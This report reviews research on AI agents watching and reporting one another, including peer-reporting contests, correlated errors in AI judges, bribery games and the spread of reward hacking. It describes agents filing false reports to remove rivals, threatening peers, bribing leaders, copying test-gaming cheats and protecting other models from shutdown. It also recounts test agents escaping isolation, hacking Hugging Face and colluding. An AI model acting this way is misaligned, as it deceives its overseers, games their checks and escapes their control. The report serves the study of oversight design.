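Offers of immunity may not expose some collusion, because agents can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages or representing what they are doing as collusion, and so would have nothing to confess. Shadow agents could still notice the pattern in the prices, but similar prices can also come from similar training or a shared rise in costs. A report that consists only of a probability is also harder to verify than the emails or invoices a human whistleblower might bring. Idowu and colleagues warn that checking false reports could take so much computing power that it overwhelms the system.

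## An experiment in which competing AI agents report each other

Idowu and colleagues feared that bounties would lead AI agents to file many false reports. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that agents file false reports even without a bounty. In their simulations, the only benefit to an agent of a successful report was having one fewer competitor.

### Three contests

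In the marketing contest, 16, 32 or 64 agents each advertise a product on the same social network. Every round, 64 simulated users look at all the posts and each vote for one or none. An agent's score is the number of votes it gets. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising standards, forbid deceptive claims, among other things.

In the chatbot contest, randomly paired agents answer the same request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner scores a point. The rules on harmful content, privacy and accuracy come from OpenAI's policies.

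In the fishery, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each can take up to 100 fish a round and scores a point per fish. The remaining fish breed, but if fewer than 100 are left, the fishery collapses and nobody scores again. The rules follow a United Nations code that requires catches to be sustainable and honestly reported.

Half the agents in every run were good and half were bad, and all ran on versions of the same open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. To make one kind of bad agent, Ye and Steinhardt gave the model extra training (fine-tuning) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved the contests or reporting, but earlier research had found that narrow training of this sort can make a model behave badly in general. Ye and Steinhardt trained the good agents in these runs on good advice and secure code.

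Other bad agents got no extra training, only a prompt. One version of the prompt told them to win at all costs. Another hinted that they could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the most explicit version told them to do so by filing reports.

Each run lasted 15 rounds. In any round, an agent could report as many others as it liked, giving a reason each time. Its instructions said that reporting violations was every agent's responsibility. Under the first rule Ye and Steinhardt tried, a single report removed the accused agent for the rest of the run. The agents could see who had been removed but not who had reported them.

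### Accusing the competition

The fine-tuned bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot contests, most of their reports were also false, and innocent agents disappeared nearly as fast as guilty ones. (Ye and Steinhardt counted an agent as innocent if it broke no rule during the run, whatever its training.)

Some agents wrote down their motive for reporting others. One marketing agent decided to report Agent 58 because its product "seems to be a direct competitor to mine". Agents had an incentive to report rivals, since removing them left more votes for the rest and a false report carried no penalty. If 16 agents share 64 votes, each gets four on average, and if half of them are removed, each remaining agent gets eight.

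The fine-tuned agents filed false reports without being trained or told to. In the marketing and chatbot contests, prompted agents lied about as often as the fine-tuned ones only when their prompt at least hinted at misusing reports. A developer could therefore create an agent that abuses a reporting system without anyone intending it. Agents based on a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved the same way. In the marketing contest, doubling the amount of bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples increased the number of false reports. The number of competitors made no clear difference.

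A few bad agents also misused private messages. Some asked others to report a third agent, and some threatened to report a competitor themselves.

In pilot runs of the chatbot contest, the agents concentrated on their answers and seldom reported even obvious violations. Ye and Steinhardt therefore told every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and whether its last opponent had broken a rule. Mentioning the two together may have contributed to the chatbot result by suggesting that agents could use reports to improve their rank. But the marketing agents filed false reports without this instruction. The pilot runs also suggest that AI agents don't automatically monitor each other, even when doing so takes almost no effort.

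### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the same fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth. Suppose 20 agents share the lake and ten of them each take 100 fish a round. Even if the other ten took nothing, the lake would be empty after the fourth harvest. At best the lake can replace 225 fish a round, or about 11 per agent. Removing an agent that takes 100 saves up to 100 fish a round, while removing one that takes only its share of what the lake can replace saves about 11. A selfish agent gains something from a false report but far more from a true one.

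In the marketing contest, an agent loses votes to honest and dishonest rivals alike, so it has no particular reason to accuse the dishonest ones. Ostrom's irrigators were in a situation more like the fishery, because a neighbour who takes water out of turn takes it from the next in line. A rival's report is more believable when the violation itself hurts the rival than when the rival would gain from removing any competitor.

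The fishery result has other possible explanations. Every agent could see exactly how many fish the others had caught, whereas deciding whether an advertisement is deceptive takes judgment. Violations were also more common in the fishery, where the AI judge that labelled the runs flagged 55% of agents, compared with 31% in marketing, so even a random accusation was more likely to be right. The higher violation rate can't be the whole explanation, because the judge flagged 56% of agents in the chatbot contest, where most of the bad agents' reports were false.

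Shared interests also have limits. Reports were free and unlimited, so an agent that cared only about fish could have reported everyone. The agents prompted to win at all costs came close to doing that, and most participants were gone within three rounds.

### Five rules for handling reports

Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of deciding whom to remove.

1. **Remove all.** Every report removes its target.
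2. **Check first.** A small AI model, the checker, reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's reason. The accused goes only if the checker finds a clear violation.
3. **Punish failed accusers.** The checker works as before, but if it rejects a report, the reporter goes instead.
4. **Weigh by reputation.** Reports from agents with a good record count for more in deciding whether to call the checker.
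5. **Escalating reputation loss.** This works like the fourth rule, except that each false report costs the reporter more than the last.

They scored each rule by tracking the share of rule-breakers it had removed against the share of innocent agents. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns below are for the fine-tuned bad agents. The last two cover all 12 combinations of three contests and four kinds of bad agent.

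| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery | Lowest of 12 | Highest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Punish failed accusers | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weigh by reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation loss | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

### How a reporter loses credibility

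Under the fourth rule, each agent starts as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. If v of its reports have since proved valid and f false, its reputation is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f). When one agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score, and calls the checker once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, so a single report from it is just enough to trigger a check.

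An agent with five valid reports and two false ones has a reputation of 7/10, which is still high enough for it to trigger a check on its own. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering, because a dishonest agent can file true reports to earn credibility for its false ones.

The fifth rule makes laundering much harder. The first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The same agent's reputation is now (2 + 5)/(3 + 5 + 3 + 6) = 7/17, or about 0.41, so it needs a second report against the same target before the checker looks. An agent that files 300 reports can lie 100 times under the fourth rule and keep its reputation at 2/3 or above, but only 9 times under the fifth.

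Over a long period, though, the fifth rule would also silence honest watchers. An honest watcher that is wrong in 5% of its reports would have a reputation of about 0.68 after 100 reports, 0.54 after 200 and 0.20 after 1,000. This hardly matters in 15 rounds, but a permanent system would have to let old mistakes expire.

### Why no rule won everywhere

Punishing failed accusers works best when bad agents lie constantly, because each lie is a reason to remove them. With the most explicit prompt, this rule scored 6.83 in the chatbot contest, compared with 1.83 for escalating reputation loss. But the rule also removes honest agents that make a mistake, and it did worse than chance against the fine-tuned chatbots.

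The reputation rules never remove an agent for a false report. A liar loses influence but stays until another agent reports its violations, so these rules are slower to remove liars but safer for honest reporters. In the fishery with fine-tuned agents, the milder reputation rule did best, probably because most reports there were true and heavy penalties silenced useful witnesses.

Escalating reputation loss came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and never scored below 1.77, which makes it the sensible choice for a platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agent it will face. It also used less computing power for checks than the second rule in eight of the 12. The exact ranking is less certain because each figure averages eight runs, and when Ye and Steinhardt tested the same rule with only four runs, its marketing score was 3.40 instead of 2.76.

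### The checker still has to be right

All the rules except the first depend on the checker. Reputation determines whose reports it examines, but the checker decides which reports are valid and so determines everyone's reputation. If it wrongly rejects an honest report, the reporter loses credibility. Ye and Steinhardt used a model with less than a hundredth as many parameters as the agents, because a large one would cost too much to run on every report. The checker was given the agents' posts and actions but not their reasoning. They did not test what would happen if an agent wrote posts to fool the checker.

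In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep AI sellers honest without a checker in a simulated online market. Under pressure to compete, the sellers invented product features in 63 to 80% of listings, even when told to be honest. The platform couldn't verify the listings, so it lowered sellers' ratings based on customer complaints. Because some satisfied customers complain by mistake, it ignored complaints up to slightly above that background rate. If the background rate were 6%, a seller might lose nothing until complaints passed 7.5%. Combined with a prompt that made sellers reflect whenever their rating fell, this achieved most of what a platform with perfect information could.

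Yang and colleagues' method estimates the background rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group. It also assumes that false complaints are mistakes by customers. In Ye and Steinhardt's contests, half the agents were bad and false reports came from rivals who stood to gain, so an agent's complaint rate would have depended on how many rivals were against it as well as how much wrong it had done. Yang and colleagues' method needs no trusted checker because it relies on many customers who have no reason to lie.

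### Do different models make different mistakes?

Ye and Steinhardt's checker was a Qwen model, like most of the agents it judged. They used GPT-5 mini to label violations for the results and tested its labels against those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 81 to 89% of agents, but both come from OpenAI, so some of that agreement could come from shared mistakes.

AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines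 AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Better checkers will make fewer errors, but several may miss the same violation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

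All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Sentences can be ambiguous, but Kohli found that the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the shortfall. Detecting misconduct is a different task, so the results may not carry over. Copies of one model help even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), using five votes from a small Qwen model instead of one raised accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

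An obvious remedy is to choose a checker from a different company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for how much this helps. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are unrelated, only 0.5% would get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, using a method that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. With those correlations, 2.9% would get past two checkers from the same family and 2.2% past two from different ones. The benefit of using different families was even less certain in their tests. Pairing across families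 reduced the share of false claims that got past both checkers from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The second checker's accuracy matters at least as much as its family, so a less accurate model from a different family can be a worse choice than a more accurate one from the same family.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that works without an answer key. The tester asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. A platform could test its checkers this way, though it would miss a shared error if both models accepted only the false statement.

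### Favouring their own kind

An AI watcher might also be less likely to recognise a mistake made by a similar model. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, and showing them which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect.

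Related models get some of the same benefit. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested four families of open models without letting any model judge its own answers. Judges supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges supported the same answers. Much of this preference was associated with the judges favouring text they found easy to predict. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. Self-monitoring looks even weaker, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate an action as safer when they believe they took it themselves.

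However, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected that many judges weren't favouring themselves. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer to it, and so may pick its own wrong answer by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and compared the votes. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant in this comparison. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no favouritism towards models from the judge's own family in its data.

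Favouritism is therefore probably real but smaller than it appeared in the first studies. A platform needs to know the cause mainly to choose a remedy. Hiding agents' names may reduce favouritism that comes from loyalty, but a checker that shares the accused agent's mistaken belief will approve the false claim whoever made it.

In Ye and Steinhardt's contests, agents reported one another even though every agent in a run came from the same base model. This gives some support to Brin's scheme, which left open whether copies of a model would compete. But models don't act as rivals in every situation. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown without being told to.

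Alliances between agents can matter more than the model they are based on. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a scientific conference where 50 AI agents submitted papers and reviewed their competitors' work. Ten of the agents belonged to two alliances of five. When the agents were based on one DeepSeek model, alliance members unfairly marked down outsiders' papers in 75 to 80% of the cases where they could, compared with 12 to 20% for the other reviewers. Members had a reason to do this because it could help an ally's paper, but when Li and colleagues told them to count only their own papers, the rate was still 39%, compared with 12% for the others.

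Li and colleagues also calculated how much an alliance can gain when its members choose whom to judge. In a simulated pool of 10,000 reviewers, an alliance of 20 got 0.243% of its papers accepted through favourable reviews when the conference assigned reviewers at random, and 71% when the conference granted 30% of members' requests to review an ally. Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally making agents review randomly chosen others. This would make friendly reviews harder to arrange. It would also limit false reports, because an agent couldn't choose which rival to accuse.

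### What the simulations leave out

Half of Ye and Steinhardt's agents were good for a whole run and half were bad, but most real agents will probably behave well in some situations and badly in others. The bad agents also didn't learn to exploit a particular rule over many runs. The laundering calculation covers one agent with a fixed habit of lying, but a group could divide the work, with some members building up credibility while others use theirs up.

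No agent knew who had reported it, so none could retaliate. But in a real market, a supplier's agent may recognise the customer behind a complaint from its details. The only penalty was permanent removal, which maximises what a rival gains from a false report. A warning or temporary suspension would reduce that gain but also deter violations less.

The most important simplification may be that removed agents never returned. Idowu and colleagues' warning about banned agents that return under new identities applies here too, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines the same problem in markets that rely on reputation. Escalating reputation loss is particularly vulnerable, because a liar whose reputation has fallen to 7/17 could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. A lower starting reputation for newcomers would help, but honest newcomers would then struggle to get their reports checked.

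An agent with many identities could also vouch for itself. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) studied ERC-8004, a public system on blockchains where AI agents receive ratings, and flagged feedback that appeared to come from fake identities. Without that feedback, many of the agents had no valid rating left.

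## What AI agents do when they can see each other's conduct

Agents that can see one another's conduct may report it, as they did in Ye and Steinhardt's contests, or they may copy it. Their choice seems to depend on what they see happen to agents that break the rules.

Economists study this with the public-goods game. Suppose five players hold 10 points each and decide how many to give to a common pool. Each point in the pool earns every player 0.5 points, including those who gave nothing. If everyone gives everything, the pool holds 50 points and each player ends with 25. If one player keeps all 10 points while the others give theirs, the pool holds 40, so the free rider ends with 30 and the others with 20.

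A player loses half a point on each point they give, whatever the others do, so a selfish player keeps everything. But if all five players keep everything, each ends with only 10 points.

### People who can see and punish

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a version of this game for money, in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round. Groups that stayed together for ten rounds gave 7.5 tokens per player on average, and only 3.2 in the last round. When players could also pay to reduce one another's earnings, the same groups gave 17 tokens on average and 18.2 in the last round. Punishment also raised giving from 3.7 tokens to 11.5 when the groups changed every round, even though punishers then had almost no chance of benefiting from the punished player's better behaviour.

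Players saw what each of the others had given in the games with punishment, but only the total in the other games. Fehr and Gächter therefore ran two extra sessions that showed individual gifts but allowed no punishment. Exposure alone did not increase giving, at least among anonymous players who couldn't build up a reputation.

Punishment can work better than exposure alone, even when nobody sees the punishment. In *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, players found out only at the end of the session whether anyone had punished them, but they kept giving, perhaps because they correctly expected others to punish free riders.

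Punishment also destroys money. In the five-player example, if each of the four givers spends 1 point to take 3 points from the free rider, the free rider drops from 30 points to 18, which is less than the 25 that everyone gets when all five give. But the givers drop from 20 to 19, and the group's total falls from 110 to 94. The group ends up worse off unless the free rider gives more in later rounds.

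Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, tested how often punishment leaves groups better off, using 7,100 people and 360 versions of the game. In the first and larger set of versions, punishment raised giving from 73% to 80% of what players held, but it lowered group earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means that nobody gives and 1 means that everybody gives everything. The effect on earnings ranged from a 44% fall to a 43% rise across settings. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to one another. Whether they could see each other's earnings also mattered, but the effects of these features depended heavily on how they were combined.

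Some players punish others who gave as much as they did, or more. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. With punishment available, players gave an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and 5.7 in Athens. In the cities where people gave least, many players punished this way. Across all the cities, players were more likely to do so if others had punished them in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but the generous players were the most likely suspects, so revenge is a plausible motive.

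Punishing generous players weakens the reason to behave well, as do the false reports in Ye and Steinhardt's contests. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Herrmann and colleagues found more punishment of generous players in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Unreliable punishment can have a similar effect. *The cost of noise* describes online games in which chance partly decided the outcome of a punishment. Players in these games punished more, including more of the generous players, and gave no more to the pool.

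### A leader who can take payments

A group can avoid feuds by paying someone to punish on everyone's behalf. *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) found that most people chose this arrangement over punishing one another, provided that it also punished second-order free riders, who gave to the shared project but not to the cost of enforcement. But players may then find it cheaper to bribe the enforcer than to contribute.

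*Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (Muthukrishna, 2018) discusses a bribery game that Muthukrishna and three colleagues ran with 274 people in Canada and published in 2017. In each round, the computer picked one player at random as leader. The others could give points to a shared pool, keep them or offer them to the leader. For each player, the leader could impose a fine, accept the payment or do neither, so a player whose payment was accepted could not be fined. Adding the option to pay the leader reduced contributions to the pool by 25%.

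The team then tried two kinds of disclosure. One showed players only what the leader gave to the pool. The other also showed every gift, every payment and every decision by the leader, without names.

The results depended on how heavily leaders could fine players and how much the pool paid. When the pool paid little but leaders could impose heavy fines, full disclosure reversed nearly all the damage from bribery: bribery had lowered contributions by 0.53 standard deviations, and disclosure raised them by 0.47. When the pool paid well, full disclosure reversed a little over half of the damage. When the pool paid little and leaders could impose only light fines, full disclosure made no difference, and showing only the leader's contributions made players give even less.

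Muthukrishna explains this by distinguishing what people see others do from what they think is right. Disclosure shows them what others do, which may help them resist bribery if they also think it is wrong or expect a penalty. If contributing brings little return and the leader has little power to punish, disclosure mainly shows them the going rate for bribes, so they consider how much to pay rather than whether to pay.

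### AI agents in the bribery game

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) had AI agents play 4,320 games of this kind. Each game had five players and 15 rounds, and each player received 10 new points per round. One player led for the whole game and could fine the others. Fined points disappeared, so every fine lowered the group's total. All the players in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

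There were three versions of the game.

- **No payments.** Players could only keep their points or give them to the pool.
- **Payments allowed.** Players could also offer points to the leader or to each other, with a short private note. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the player who made it, unlike in the Canadian game.
- **Paying free rider.** One player followed a fixed script, giving nothing to the pool and offering the leader 1 point in every round.

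In half the games, players saw only their own results. In the other half, they also saw what everyone had given to the pool and offered to the leader, which offers the leader had accepted, and whom the leader had fined.

Baltaji and Varshney instructed every agent to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders received no other goal, some were also told to maximise the group's earnings, and some were given both goals and told to put the group first whenever the two conflicted. They also varied the pool's return and the size of the fines a leader could impose.

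The table shows how much disclosure changed the group's earnings. The first column is calculated from the averages that Baltaji and Varshney report.

| Model and leader's goal | No payments | Payments allowed | Paying free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | +6.4% | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| Luna, own and group earnings | +4.5% | −1.5% | −12.4% |
| Luna, group first | +1.2% | −2.0% | −3.5% |
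| Haiku, own earnings | −1.7% | +3.7% | −4.5% |
| Haiku, own and group earnings | −1.4% | +0.8% | −6.1% |
| Haiku, group first | +6.7% | +9.1% | −8.6% |

The last column is the strongest evidence. Disclosure lowered earnings in all six rows, and only the 3.5% fall could easily be due to chance. In the middle column, only the 7.3% fall and the 9.1% rise are statistically significant. Baltaji and Varshney did not test the differences in the first column for significance, but those differences do not suggest that disclosure does harm when nobody can pay the leader.

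### Seeing that payment works

In the Luna groups, disclosure let members see that paying the leader reduced fines. When payments were possible but not disclosed, leaders with no group goal fined free riders an average of 7.7 points if they offered nothing and 1.8 if they offered a payment. A player who gave all 10 points to the pool would lose 5, because the pool returned 0.5 points to the giver for each point given. A player who kept all 10 and paid the leader 1 point would lose only 2.8, including the average fine of 1.8.

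This comparison doesn't prove that payments bought leniency, because members chose whether to pay. But that is the most likely explanation, since Luna leaders were also more lenient toward payers among members who had given the same amount to the pool.

The scripted free rider consistently paid a little and gave nothing. Under leaders with no group goal, adding this player barely changed what the other members gave when nobody could see its conduct (6.28 points per round without the free rider and 6.29 with it). With disclosure, they gave 3.15. Disclosure also raised members' own offers to Luna leaders nine- to sixteenfold, from 0.05 points a round or less.

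Telling leaders to care about the group helped only partly. When free riders didn't pay, Luna leaders with a group goal fined them only about 2 points, perhaps because each fine reduced the total the leaders were supposed to increase. The leaders still gave smaller fines to free riders who did pay. When groups with such leaders kept up their earnings under disclosure, it was mainly because the leader gave more to the pool, while the other members gave no more than before. A leader who makes up for free riders this way may keep a project going, but gives nobody a reason to stop free riding.

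Disclosure lowered earnings for Claude Haiku 5.5 when the scripted free rider was present, but bribery doesn't explain this. The model's members hardly ever offered the leader anything, and its leaders generally didn't reward those who did. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing a free rider was enough to make other members give less, even when the leader fined it.

Many people react the same way. Fehr and Gächter call them conditional cooperators, meaning that they give if others do. The script may also have exaggerated the effect. The free rider never changed its behaviour however often the leader fined it, so the members kept seeing punishment fail. An unscripted agent might have started to give after being fined, and the others would then have seen punishment work.

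Without the scripted player, disclosure helped one kind of Haiku group, those whose leaders were told to put the group first. Members' gifts in these groups rose from 1.93 to 2.78 points. Gifts started very low, so this is weak evidence that disclosure can sustain cooperation.

When disclosure revealed that a leader in these games took bribes, members couldn't fine or replace the leader. They could only give less or start paying bribes too. Baltaji and Varshney cite an experiment by Seyedin and colleagues in which AI leaders had to win elections, and full disclosure did make those leaders keep their promises. Disclosure may therefore restrain leaders only if those who see the misconduct can penalize or replace them.

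### Copying a cheat at work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents writing software copy misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returned the wrong answer only for the faulty test's input.

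The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, though Vaid counted an agent once for each round it worked. About 80% of them ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so much of the evidence from both this study and the bribery games reflects how that model behaves.

When working alone, 7% of Luna agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The software labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. One of those tests was wrong, so the software accepted cheats and rejected honest work.

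Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect, because the cheats came from the teams themselves and some problems may have prompted more cheating than others. But in other experiments, Vaid placed a cheat in the record. One accepted cheat raised the share of Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. For an older model, GPT-4.1, the share rose from 9% to 86%.

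The 44% figure is high because agents don't need an example to start cheating. In the first team experiment, 33% cheated while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was left out. Agents can therefore learn from an explanation of the grading which kinds of cheating will be accepted.

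### Seen, punished or tolerated

Several of Vaid's experiments let agents see the cheat and varied what else they learned about it. The rows below come from different experiments with Luna agents, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no word on how grading worked | 6% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat with no label, and a warning in the team chat | 21% |
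| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had reversed, with a penalty for the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Seeing misconduct led many agents to copy it, even when nobody had approved it. Almost all agents copied it when they saw it tolerated. Fewer did when they saw it punished, but about two-thirds still copied a cheat whose author had been penalized. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

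Agents can learn from the record that cheating is accepted, as well as how to do it. They often wrote that they were copying the cheat because the team had accepted it, and changing only the label had a large effect on what they did. But acceptance can't explain why so many agents copied a cheat that had been rejected. No honest program could pass every test, so the cheat may have been the only working answer they had seen.

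Admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1 and from 95% to 81% for Luna. This suggests some agents cheated because they relied on the test more than on the instructions.

When both problems were in the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% compared with 32%. Starting a new conversation may therefore be a simple way to limit this effect.

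### Warnings in a large network

Cheating can also spread between agents that see only part of the group's work. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always did honest work. The share of the other agents that cheated reached 30% after three rounds when the planted honest agents were silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings that named the faulty test.

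Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the same networks moved on to a second problem. The spread of cheating probably depended on the problem as well as the neighbours.

The number of warnings and where they appeared both affected how many agents cheated. In teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. When an honest agent put its objection in the shared record, above its own code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat. The same kind of message worked far better in the team chat, possibly because agents read the chat as advice and the record as a list of solutions.

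The warnings in these experiments were all true, but a rival could post false ones to stop others from using a good solution. Vaid's teams also had no reason to compete, so an honest agent lost nothing by speaking up.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Its training may explain this, but the study included only one Anthropic model and one type of problem. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

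### What to show, to whom and when

An operator can give different information to auditors and to other agents. Suppose several AI agents buy supplies for a hospital, and orders above $5,000 need a manager's approval. One agent splits a $9,000 order into two of $4,500, and both go through without approval. If all the agents can read the full log, the others learn that splitting an order avoids the limit.

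The hospital could instead show the complete entries to its auditor and send the other agents a notice that splitting orders breaks the rules and that the auditor has cancelled this one. The notice would leave out most of the method. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from a shared record stops cheating from spreading, but the experiments so far don't settle this.

Monitoring should be done by someone who can act on what they see. In the bribery games, members who saw that the leader took payments could only take part or give up. An auditor who can cancel orders, or an owner who can replace the leader, can make better use of the same information.

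Hiding conduct from peers makes wrongdoing harder to catch, because peers are often the first to recognise it. It also helps a corrupt leader strike private deals. Baltaji and Varshney describe a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which open channels spread cheating through a large group of AI agents but also let honest agents detect it and organise against it. According to Vaid, those honest agents lacked the tools to stop it. Peers who can see each other's work therefore need a way to get it suspended or reviewed, as well as a place to complain.

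More openness between agents can also help them collude. Baltaji and Varshney cite work by Shi and colleagues, who found that agents colluded less when they could see less of their past dealings. An operator could therefore keep the full history for auditors and give each agent only the part its task requires.

Timing may be the easiest thing to improve. In one of Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated if a warning accompanied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before it does. The hospital could likewise hold an unusual order until a check is complete, and only then let other agents see it as a precedent. This would slow honest work too, so it makes most sense for records that many agents will copy. If a bad decision has already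 gone out, a visible reversal is still worthwhile, since it cut copying from 96% to 68%.

The operator also has to decide how much of the punishment to show. People kept giving when they couldn't see punishment but expected it. Neither Vaid nor Baltaji and Varshney tested whether AI agents would do the same. The bribery games disclosed members' conduct and the leader's decisions together, so it is unclear which disclosure caused the harm. A game that revealed only the fines, or only the gifts, would help distinguish their effects.

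Models differ so much that an operator should test its own agents before giving them a shared record. Testing agents one at a time would miss the problem, since Luna agents rarely cheated when they worked alone and hadn't been told how the grading worked. The hospital could plant a split order in the record, mark it as approved, and count how many agents copy it and how many report it.

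## AI developers under outside scrutiny

Vaid's agents could cheat only on programming exercises. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board. Most of the agents that could see the misconduct joined in.

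Each agent left a long written record of what it did and why. But OpenAI held almost all of these records, so what the public learned depended on what OpenAI noticed, what it chose to publish and which outsiders it gave access to.

### Hugging Face raises the alarm

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. A language model that it uses to pick out suspicious events from its security data helped flag the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, said that an AI system had broken in and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose AI was responsible.

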